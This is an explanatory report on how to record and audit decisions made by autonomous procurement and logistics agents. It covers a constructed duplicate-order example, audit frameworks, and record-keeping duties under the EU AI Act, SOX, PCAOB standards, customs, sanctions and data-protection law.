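# Decision traceability for autonomous supply-chain agents: reconstructing machine-speed decisions for an audit

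## What supply-chain agents decide and what an audit must establish

A supply-chain agent is software that makes and carries out procurement, logistics or inventory decisions within set limits, without a person approving each one. It may place a purchase order, choose a carrier, reroute a container or change how much stock a warehouse keeps. Such agents predate the current interest in AI. A reorder rule in an ERP system (enterprise resource planning software, which holds a company's orders, stock and accounts) counts as an agent if its orders go out without a buyer's approval. More recently, companies have begun to let language models make some of these decisions.

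Decision traceability means keeping enough data about each decision for an outsider to establish later what data the agent had, what its limits permitted, how it chose the action and who is accountable for it. An auditor who doubts a human buyer's order can ask the buyer, but mostly can't question software this way. Querying a fixed rule reveals nothing beyond the rule itself, and a language model asked the next morning why it picked a supplier will generate a new answer that may have little to do with how it made the choice. The auditor therefore works from the decision record, which is everything stored about one decision: the state, the constraints, the logic, the action and the result.

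### What the agents do

Inventory agents decide when to reorder an item and how much to buy. Procurement agents ask for quotes, pick suppliers, negotiate terms and issue purchase orders. Logistics agents handle transport. The consultancy Deloitte describes one that detects shipment demand, requests and compares carrier bids, checks them against contracts and company policy, and books the carrier. In practice these roles overlap, since one late container can lead to a new order, a new carrier and a new stock target.

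In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) group the work by the stage at which a company hands over authority. Some agents only interpret information, such as by spotting odd demand or flagging a risky supplier. Others plan and act within preset boundaries in replenishment, production scheduling and transport planning. Coordinating agents allocate tasks to other agents and manage exceptions, and Trumpler and colleagues see this role as having the most influence over the whole system. A wrong risk flag is harder to audit than a replenishment decision, because the replenishment decision ends in an order that someone can look up, while the flag may leave no document of its own and show up only as business that went to another supplier.

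The same paper separates authority from autonomy. Authority is the set of decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with authority to spend $12,000 has little autonomy if a buyer reviews every order first. An auditor can therefore establish an agent's authority from a policy document, but needs records of its runs to establish its autonomy.

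Speed makes this harder. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) describe a loop of detecting, deciding, acting and learning that once took days and can now close in minutes. Metzger works for SAP, which sells ERP software, so this is partly a vendor's claim. But even a smaller speedup means that nobody is watching each decision as it happens.

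### What drives them

Four kinds of engine turn data into decisions, and many agents combine them.

The simplest agent follows a fixed rule, such as "when stock falls below this level, order up to that one". The same inputs always give the same order, so an auditor who has the inputs can recalculate it by hand.

An optimisation solver takes an objective (usually the lowest total cost) and a list of constraints, and searches for the best plan. Truck loading and routing are typical uses. In TechTarget's *GenAI is ready for more autonomy but supply chains are not*, Chris Burchett of the software company Blue Yonder counts both among the tasks that companies can automate reliably. A solver's answer is harder to check than a rule's, because one changed freight rate can change the whole plan, and a solver that hits its time limit may return the best plan it has found so far, which may not be the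 best possible.

In supply chains, models trained on past data often forecast demand, delivery times or the chance that a supplier fails. The forecast becomes a decision once a rule or a solver acts on it. Nobody can find the reason for a forecast by reading the model's parameters, as they could by reading a reorder rule. Retraining also changes the forecasts, so the auditor has to know which version of the model ran.

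Language models can read quotes, contracts and emails, call other software as tools, and choose among options that nobody has quantified. Trumpler and colleagues contrast them with earlier multi-agent systems, which relied on handwritten decision rules, structured data and fixed communication protocols, and coped badly with situations their programmers had not foreseen. A language-model agent can also plan its own sequence of tasks while it runs. The workflow diagram for older automation told an auditor what the software would do, but when an agent plans for itself, the auditor has to rely on the trace, the ordered record of the steps, tool calls and results in one run.

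The choice of language model also matters a good deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew more about demand than the seller bargained over a quantity and a payment. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, against 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. When models bargained against themselves under a common prompting regime, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval layers, cost checks and human sign-off that companies put around such systems, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate of how often real procurement agents sign bad contracts. But a record stating only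 that "a language model negotiated the price" would omit which model it was, a factor that affected the price.

### How far companies have deployed them

Published estimates of AI agent adoption differ widely. Capgemini, a consultancy, surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries and found that 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents, up from 16% in 2025, according to MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*. Manufacturing Dive reports that in IBM's own survey, more than half of supply-chain executives said they were already deploying agents to automate workflows. Capgemini's figure is lower even though it includes pilots. Both firms sell work in this area, so neither is a disinterested source, and neither percentage measures how many decisions go through without a person approving them.

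The research firm Gartner expects that in 2030 just 5% of organizations that automate their supply-chain planning will leave a tenth or more of their planning decisions to software alone, according to IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026). It sees more potential in routine operational decisions, including replenishment, than in network design or inventory policy. Gartner has also estimated that about half of cross-functional supply-chain software will use agents for autonomous decisions by 2030, as Manufacturing Dive notes. The two forecasts are compatible because companies can have software with this feature without handing decisions over to it. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025, only 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes, while the rest were applying AI incrementally or scaling it gradually.

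In Capgemini's survey, the share of executives who expect fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25% in a year, and 84% say people must keep the authority to validate an AI system's decisions.

Individual companies report much larger operations, though these accounts come from the companies themselves or their suppliers. The freight broker C.H. Robinson says its more than 30 agents have processed over three million freight shipment tasks, according to Deloitte's *the agentic supply chain*, but a task need not be a decision. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. Liang and Xu write that Walmart's agents negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases that buyers rarely have time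 for. They cite the website of Pactum, which sells the agents.

Companies seem to hand over mostly small, repetitive decisions to agents. David Vallejo of SAP told TechTarget that businesses can let many lower-impact decisions run "lights out", with no human involvement, but still want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect commitments to customers. Josh Medow, who runs the medical shipping company Mercury, does not expect to let AI act alone when a flight delay affects a shipment from Boston to London, because the fix may mean finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options and updating the customs broker. This suggests that an auditor will face a very large number of decisions, most of them too small for anyone to have looked at.

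Many companies have also not finished deciding what their agents may do. In March and April 2026, Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives in North America, Western Europe and Asia/Pacific (Gibson, 2026, *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*). In the survey, 18% said they had fully defined when AI can operate autonomously and when a human must approve, the lowest result among seven readiness measures (MHL News, *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain*). Auditors of the other 82% may well find agents whose limits are partly unwritten.

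### An example order

The following order is constructed, and no company placed it. It needs a few terms from inventory management. Stock on hand is what sits in the warehouse. Stock on order is what the company has bought but not yet received. Backorders are units that customers have ordered and the company still owes them. The inventory position combines all three:

inventory position = stock on hand + stock on order − backorders

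Reorder rules are normally based on the inventory position, which includes goods already on order, rather than on stock on hand alone. Otherwise an agent would reorder the same goods every night until the first delivery arrived.

The company's rule for one item is to order enough to bring the inventory position up to 1,400 units when it falls below 600. At 02:14 a replenishment agent reads 420 units on hand and 0 on order, and there are no backorders. The inventory position is therefore 420, so the rule calls for 1,400 − 420 = 980 units. A language model then chooses the supplier. Supplier A offers a price of $11.40 a unit and delivery in 21 days, and supplier B offers $12.00 and delivery in 5 days. The model chooses B, and the agent buys the 980 units for $11,760. The agent may spend up to $12,000 per order, and all agents together may spend up to $20,000 per supplier per day.

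At 02:08, however, another of the company's agents had ordered 800 units of the same item from supplier B, also at $12 each, for $9,600. That order did not appear in the data feed until 02:20, six minutes after the replenishment agent had read the feed.

With the 800 units included, the true inventory position at 02:14 was 420 + 800 = 1,220, well above 600, so the rule would have ordered nothing. The company ends up with a position of 2,200 units against a target of 1,400. The two orders to supplier B total $21,360, which is $1,360 over the daily limit, although each is within the per-order limit.

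The choice of supplier is harder to judge. Buying from A would have cost $588 less, at $11,172, but the goods would have arrived 16 days later. On the figures the agent had, paying extra for speed makes sense if the company sells more than about 20 units a day, because 420 units would then run out before A could deliver. If it sells five a day, the faster delivery had little benefit. An auditor who lacks the demand figure the model was given, if any, cannot tell which case applied.

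### Who audits the decision

Different people may want to examine this order, and they want different things from it.

Internal auditors work for the company, report to its board, and check whether the company's controls worked. Here they would want to know how two agents together exceeded a limit that neither had exceeded alone, why nothing stopped the second order, and whether the same thing has happened with other suppliers.

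The financial-statement auditor is an outside firm that gives an opinion on the accounts. It checks whether the recorded purchases, stock and debts to suppliers are real, complete, correctly valued and in the right period. In most companies, $11,760 is too small to affect that opinion. This auditor cares more about the control over thousands of such orders, and about surplus stock that the company may never sell for its book value.

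If the goods cross a border, customs authorities ask what the goods are, where they come from and what the buyer paid. They have little interest in why the agent bought them. Authorities that enforce sanctions ask who the supplier was and whether the company checked the supplier before buying.

If the company notices the duplicate in the morning and tries to cancel, the counterparty, Supplier B, will want to establish that the order came from the company, when and on what terms, and that the agent had authority to place it. The internal limit of $20,000 may not help the company much against a supplier that didn't know about it. In a dispute, the supplier also has good reason to doubt a log that the company wrote and stored itself.

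Only some of these questions come with a legal duty to keep records, but a company can practise answering all of them. PYMNTS describes a proposal by Rohan Sharma, writing for the World Economic Forum, for a "synthetic subpoena drill", in which management has to defend one high-stakes agent decision as if under legal scrutiny. An auditor can take weeks to examine a decision that took two seconds, as long as the company captured the right data when the agent made it. The claim in the same account that nobody can retroactively audit systems that operate at machine speed therefore goes too far.

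### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of using that evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which seems to follow from these definitions.

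Operational monitoring, or observability, is meant to help the people who run a system notice when it breaks. A dashboard for the replenishment agent would have shown a healthy run at 02:14, in which the data feed and the model responded and the order went out. This information is accurate but has no bearing on the supplier limit. Nian and colleagues point out more generally that a dashboard can show prompts and tool names and still lack approvals, the caller's identity or any protection against later changes to the log.

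They also answer the objection that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them afterwards. They agree that blocking matters, but argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. The example order supports this, because a check at 02:14 that relied on the same data feed would have let the order through.

### The five-part verdict

Nian and colleagues then ask what must be true of a system before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding on compliance, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the evidence's integrity. The table applies this definition to the example order.

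| Part of the verdict | Auditor's question | The example order |
|---|---|---|
| Action (*s*) | What happened? | A purchase order to supplier B for 980 units at $12 |
| Context (*c*) | In what circumstances? | The agent read 420 on hand and 0 on order; a language model compared A and B; the 02:08 order was missing from the feed |
| Compliance (*ν*) | Did it keep to the policy? | Yes for the limit per order, no for the daily limit per supplier |
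| Responsibility (*r*) | Who or what was responsible? | Candidates are either agent, the late data feed, and the people who set up the agents and their limits |
| Integrity (*σ*) | Is the evidence trustworthy? | This depends on whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed |

Any of these parts can be inadequate even when the others are sound. The record of an action is inadequate if the log shows that the agent queried the stock database but omits the query and the answer, because the auditor cannot tell what the agent read. Missing context tends to be harder to notice, because many logs leave out rejections and retries. If an agent tries to place a $15,000 order, fails the check on the $12,000 limit and then places two orders of $7,500, a log of completed orders would show two ordinary purchases.

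The finding on compliance always refers to one stated policy, so the example needs two. It can also be neither "comply" nor "violate" when the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. The other four parts all depend on integrity, since a complete and detailed record is of little use if someone could have edited it afterwards.

The scheme seems least finished for this use in its treatment of responsibility. Nian and colleagues consider a chain that runs from a user through an agent to the tools and services it calls, sometimes with a human approval in between. Tracing this chain shows which component caused the outcome. But a board or court can't hold a data feed or an agent accountable, so the auditor also needs to know which person or department deployed each component, set its limits and was supposed to monitor it.

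The scheme has other limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. They argue informally that the five parts are necessary and sufficient but offer no formal proof. Their evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. They also restrict compliance to rules that a machine can check, such as "No more than $20,000 per supplier per day." That excludes rules like "Choose the supplier that serves the company best," and many of the interesting disagreements in procurement will be about rules like this. In those cases the verdict can still supply the action and its context, but a person has to judge whether the action complied.

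### Reconstruction, replay and rerun

An auditor can work back from the evidence to the decision in three ways. Reconstruction establishes what happened from stored records, without running anything again. Replay runs the harness again but feeds it the stored model outputs and tool results. The harness is the ordinary code around a language model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and can write the log. A rerun uses the model or solver to make the decision again from the stored state.

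For the example order, reconstruction would show that the agent read 0 units on order at 02:14. Replay would test whether the code, given that reading and the stored choice of supplier B, again produces an order for 980 units at $12. A rerun would have the language model choose between suppliers A and B again, and it might pick A because its answers to the same question can vary between runs.

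## Which laws and auditing standards require a record

Reconstruction, replay and rerun all depend on records the company has kept. Several laws in the EU and the United States, most of them older than language models, require a company to keep parts of the decision record for an ordinary purchase, but no single law requires the complete record.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes logging duties only on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor it in use. The provider is the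 organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out themselves which events are relevant.

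Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A company that builds an agent for its own use is normally both provider and deployer. If a company rents an agent instead, the logs may be on the vendor's servers, and the company's access to them may depend on the contract.

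These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

### Whether a supply-chain agent is high-risk

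A fixed reorder rule probably falls outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The language model that chose supplier B is an AI system, so its status under the Act depends on how it is used.

Annex III covers eight areas, listed in Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Purchasing and stock control are not among them. Critical infrastructure comes closest, but according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, it covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas,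 heating or electricity. An agent that buys spare parts for a power company isn't obviously a safety component. The Omnibus also narrowed that term, which, according to Mondaq, now excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. The replenishment agent in the example order is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, and the Act would not require the company to log anything about the 980 units.

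An agent that assigns work to people may be covered by point 4 of Annex III, which includes systems that allocate tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An agent that sends the nearest free lorry to a pickup may well fall outside this wording, but one that gives the best routes to the drivers with the fastest past deliveries falls within it. The same distinction applies in a warehouse between assigning picking jobs by shelf location and assigning them by each worker's picking rate.

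A system that assigns work may still be high-risk even if a dispatcher confirms each assignment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the key issue is whether the system materially influences employment decisions, and a system can qualify even when a manager formally makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas, including those that only do preparatory work, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. The exemptions also exclude systems that profile people, and EU data-protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026),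 the guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 June 2026.

A single logistics agent could do both kinds of work. When a container arrives late, it might book another carrier and also move a night shift to different workers. Only the shift change falls in a listed area, but the company can hardly build a logging system that leaves out the booking. A company that intends the agent to do both would do better to log both.

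### The draft logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to supply details that Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and ties it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

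Neither standard appears to have been published by early October 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that 24970 had just become a final draft and that 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still describes a final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but offers only a 2025 draft. The European standards body CEN plans to publish 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of 24970 two weeks later, which would give providers about six months before the first deadline.

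The 2025 draft of 24970 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) describes logs that can contain inputs, outputs, decisions, errors and snapshots of the system's status. Most of this is optional. The provider chooses which events to log based on risk and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. Entries "should" have timestamps precise enough for the type of event and, where technically feasible, appear in chronological order.

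Most of the mandatory content concerns failures. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes and messages, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These records would help an auditor trace the agent that fails a check on a $15,000 order and then places two orders for $7,500 each, if the company treats the failed check as an error. They would help less with the example order, because no component reported an error that night.

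The May 2026 draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (18229-1) defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If the company's data feed should refresh every five minutes, a missed refresh is an event. The draft also links how long a provider keeps logs to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

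But harm here means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and property damage counts only if it can lead to one of these. Surplus stock and a $1,360 overspend would not qualify. The draft's idea of traceability is also too narrow for a purchasing audit. CEN takes traceability under Article 12 to mean that the logs allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The replenishment agent could pass that test even if it bought 980 unneeded units.

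### Internal control over financial reporting

Other duties apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each year, management must assess whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion. SEC rules require management to keep evidence that reasonably supports its assessment, though Section 404 does not list any specific logs. If management relies on the $12,000 order limit as a control, it needs evidence that the limit worked for the whole period in which it relied on it.

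An older provision, Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, fits the example order more closely. It requires these companies to keep books and records that reflect their transactions in reasonable detail, and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions are "executed in accordance with management's general or specific authorization". The limit of $20,000 per supplier per day is an authorization of this kind, and the two agents together exceeded it. Since the standard is reasonable assurance, one small breach doesn't show that the company broke the law. A control that fails every time the data feed runs late would be harder to defend.

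Most companies assess their controls against *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013) from COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing associations. Its 17 principles include controls over technology, segregation of duties as part of control activities, and the use of relevant, good-quality information. The late feed is therefore as much a control problem under it as a badly set spending limit.

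The outside auditor follows standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). AS 2201 governs the audit of internal control, and AS 1105 governs audit evidence. The PCAOB amended AS 1105 in 2024 for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amended standard specifically covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either the information or the controls over it. These requirements apply to Supplier B's quote of $12.00 if the auditor uses it as evidence. A copy of the price in the agent's log would not be enough if anyone could have changed the price before it was logged.

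### Whether a control has to be reproducible

AS 2201 lets auditors rely on earlier tests of fully automated controls instead of repeating them every year, because software does not have lapses of attention as people do. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking. For example, an auditor who has tested that the ERP system rejects orders above $12,000 may rely on that test in later years, as long as the program has not changed and the company still has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

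This reasoning is weaker when a company uses a language model as a control, for instance to check that invoices match orders. Because the model's answers vary, one correct answer is little evidence that the next thousand will be correct. The vendor may also update the model without changing its name, leaving the auditor without a stable version to test. Someone could conclude that auditors can't give an opinion on such a control under the current standards.

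The standards are technology-neutral. AS 2201 requires evidence that a control is well designed and works in practice, and more evidence where the risk of failure is higher. It does not require a control to produce the same output each time it receives the same input. Auditors have long tested controls that people carry out, and people are not perfectly consistent either. An auditor examines a sample of a clerk's invoice matching, and could do the same with a model's.

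The reply seems to be a correct reading of the standards, but it means the auditor loses the benefit of benchmarking and needs a record of each operation in the sample. A model can also repeat one mistake across thousands of invoices before anyone notices, whereas several clerks are less likely to all make the same mistake.

The objection also affects fewer agents than it might seem to. In the example order, the model made the business decision of which supplier to use, while ordinary code applied the spending limit, which is a control. The auditor can therefore benchmark the limit in the usual way, even if the model would pick supplier A tomorrow.

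In July 2025 the European Commission published for comment a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft would limit AI in critical manufacturing uses to models that always give the same output for the same input, and it states that companies should not use large language models for those uses.

### Customs, sanctions and medicines

US customs rules require importers to keep any information that pertains to an import and that they make or normally keep in the ordinary course of business. This includes machine-readable data and the programs needed to retrieve it in usable form. If the 980 units come from abroad, the purchase order and the price of $12 clearly qualify. The agent's stored comparison of suppliers A and B may also qualify if the company routinely keeps one. Better logging can therefore increase what customs officials may demand to see.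 In the EU, the Union Customs Code requires companies to keep the documents and information needed for customs controls.

Export-control rules apply when a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad, so an agent that reroutes a shipment through another country can create records that the company has to keep. The US Export Administration Regulations and the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) each set their own retention periods for these records.

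The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, requires a full and accurate record of every transaction subject to its regulations. In March 2025, OFAC extended the retention period from five to ten years, after Congress gave the government more time to bring cases. This duty may not cover an ordinary purchase from a supplier not affected by sanctions. But if the company later learns that the supplier had a sanctioned owner, it will want to show that it checked the supplier and which version of the sanctions list it used.

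For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation 21 CFR Part 11 requires companies to keep secure, time-stamped audit trails that show when operators created, changed or deleted an electronic record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The rule is worded for human operators, so a company whose agent writes to such a record has to decide how to identify the agent and the person responsible for it. Part 11 applies only to records that other FDA rules require. Those rules require records of an ingredient's receipt and testing, for example, but generally do not require a company to explain why it chose the supplier. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act also requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to keep information about each sale of a prescription drug.

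### The precedent of algorithmic trading

Financial regulators faced high-speed automated decisions long before purchasing departments did. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and the staff of two federal agencies took almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the national securities exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, to plan and build the Consolidated Audit Trail.

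Under this system, exchanges and brokers report each time they receive, originate, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and include the time and the main terms. Identifiers link the reports, so regulators can follow an order from one firm to the next. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official US time, or within one second for orders that people handle manually. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds.

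In the EU, the main law is MiFID II, the directive on markets in financial instruments. Firms that use high-frequency algorithms must keep time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones. A 2017 technical standard, since replaced by a 2025 regulation, required these firms to keep their business clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds and record timestamps to the microsecond or finer. Other technical standards require firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision, with a unique identifier for each set of code or trading strategy. When a firm makes a material change to its trading software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

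The rules on identity and linking would be worth copying in procurement. Under similar rules, the orders at 02:08 and 02:14 would each have carried the code of the agent that placed it, and an auditor could have found both by searching for supplier B. The clock tolerances matter less. Clocks accurate to a second would have been enough for two orders six minutes apart, though agents that react to one another within milliseconds would need more accurate clocks.

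Trading rules do not generally require firms to store everything an algorithm read or the reasoning that led to an order. Regulators can do without much of this information because exchanges keep detailed records of market prices and orders. No such central record exists for a company's inventory or the private quotes it receives, so if the company does not save this data, an auditor may have no other source for it.

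### How long to keep the records, and what to delete

The table gives the main minimum periods. Some have exceptions, and national tax and accounting laws often add longer ones.

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI systems | Provider and deployer | 6 months, or longer if the purpose calls for it | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| Technical documentation of high-risk AI systems | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | AI Act, Article 18 |
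| Audit working papers | Outside auditor | 7 years from the date the auditor permits use of its report | PCAOB AS 1215 |
| US import records | Importer | Generally 5 years from entry | 19 CFR 163.4 |
| EU customs records | Company concerned | At least 3 years, usually from the end of the year | Union Customs Code, Article 51 |
| US export records | Parties to the export | 5 years from the export or a later related event | 15 CFR 762.6 |
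| EU dual-use export records | Exporter | 5 years from the end of the year of export | Regulation (EU) 2021/821, Article 27 |
| Transactions under US sanctions rules | Parties to the transaction | 10 years | 31 CFR 501.601 |
| US drug production and ingredient records | Manufacturer | Generally 1 year after the batch expires | 21 CFR 211.180 |
| US prescription-drug sales | Trading partners | 6 years | Drug Supply Chain Security Act |
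| High-frequency trading orders in the EU | Trading firm | 5 years | Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, Article 28 |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Central repository | 5 years | SEC Rule 613 |

Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 is not listed because it sets no retention period for a company's own logs. A company that applies the AI Act's six-month period to all its logs could have problems in its first annual audit, because logs from January would be gone by the end of July, months before the auditor finishes testing the year.

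Keeping everything for ten years can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because purchasing records contain personal data, such as the names of sales staff, the buyer who set a limit, or a self-employed driver. Under the GDPR, a company may keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can in many cases demand erasure. There are exceptions for data that EU or national law requires the company to keep, and for legal claims. A US duty does not count under the first exception, so a European company that keeps a driver's name for ten years because of OFAC would have to justify this in some other way. Data-protection law can also override the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act.

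Companies can reduce the conflict by storing names separately. The decision record would contain the price, quantity, agent version and a reference number, and a second file with its own deletion date would link that number to a person. The decision record remains personal data as long as the company can make that link, and it may remain so afterwards if the route and time identify one driver. The company also has to plan for deletion when it designs the log, because a hash chain exposes later changes and a careless erasure can look like tampering.

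Trade secrets create a similar tension. The record of the example order contains supplier A's price of $11.40, which A may have given in confidence. US and EU law protect a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and confidentiality agreements often require the recipient to destroy the information once negotiations end. The auditor needs the price to judge whether choosing B made sense, but supplier B has no good claim to see it in a dispute about whether its own order was valid. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires outsiders to have permission to access the logs and to guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

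A company cannot always rely on trade secrecy to refuse to explain an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person affected by such a decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the person's interests against the company's. A driver who loses work through a fully automated decision could probably rely on the same right, but a supplier that is a company could not, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

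## Recording what the agent knew

A company can keep every purchase order for ten years and still have no record of the stock figures its agent used to place them. The ERP system will show an auditor that the agent ordered 980 units at 02:14, but the stock level shown next to the order will be the level at the time of the audit.

### Why the current database is not enough

An ordinary business database holds only the latest value of each field. When 50 units leave the warehouse, the software replaces 420 with 370, and the 420 is lost unless something else saved it. In *Event Sourcing* (2005), Fowler gives the example of a program that tracks ships. After the "King Roy" sails from San Francisco to Hong Kong, the program shows the ship in Hong Kong and keeps no record that it was in San Francisco.

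Late corrections are harder to notice. Suppose a stock count on Friday shows that the shelf held only 390 units on Tuesday night, and a clerk enters the correction with Tuesday's date. The stock history will give 390 for that night, even if an agent read 420 and acted on it.

Agents also often read from a copy of the ERP data, such as a feed or a reporting database, so that their queries don't slow down the main system. These copies are updated with a delay. In the example, the 02:08 order took 12 minutes to reach the feed. An auditor who queries the ERP system will see that order, but won't be able to tell that it was missing from the data the agent used.

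*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, found little work on tracing an action back to the data behind it. If the system did not store that link when the agent acted, auditors can inspect only the data's current value.

### The read set

The data an agent reads for one decision are called its read set, a term from database engineering. The state snapshot is the saved read set, with each value as it stood in the source the agent read from. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) record which fact each item is, the value observed and the version that applied. An auditor will also want the query and the time of the read.

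For the example order, the read set contains 420 on hand, 0 on order, 0 backorders, the two suppliers' quotes and whatever demand figure the model received. The zeros are easy to miss because a query that finds no open orders returns an empty list. A log that saves only the returned rows would save nothing, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the query found no orders or never ran.

Saving the whole ERP database for each decision would cost far more and also mislead auditors. A full copy made at 02:14 would include the 800 units from the 02:08 order, which were not in the data the agent had.

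Bhadane and colleagues tested a related choice, which data to watch, using software that withdraws an approval when the data behind it change. In five scripted cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. Watching the whole case file led to 74 repeat decisions and five needless withdrawals, while watching only the read set, the data each approval relied on, led to neither. In a separate set of 42 cases, both methods caught the same 15 outdated approvals. The researchers wrote the cases and listed the relevant data themselves, so the test doesn't show that a company could list everything relevant. Some of them also appear to work for a vendor of such software. A company that is unsure what is relevant should save too much, because a missing value may be impossible to recover and an extra one only takes up storage.

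The harness should record what data the agent reads, because language models report this unreliably. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked small models to state the version of the data they were acting on. One, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one in its input in 43.7% of its proposals.

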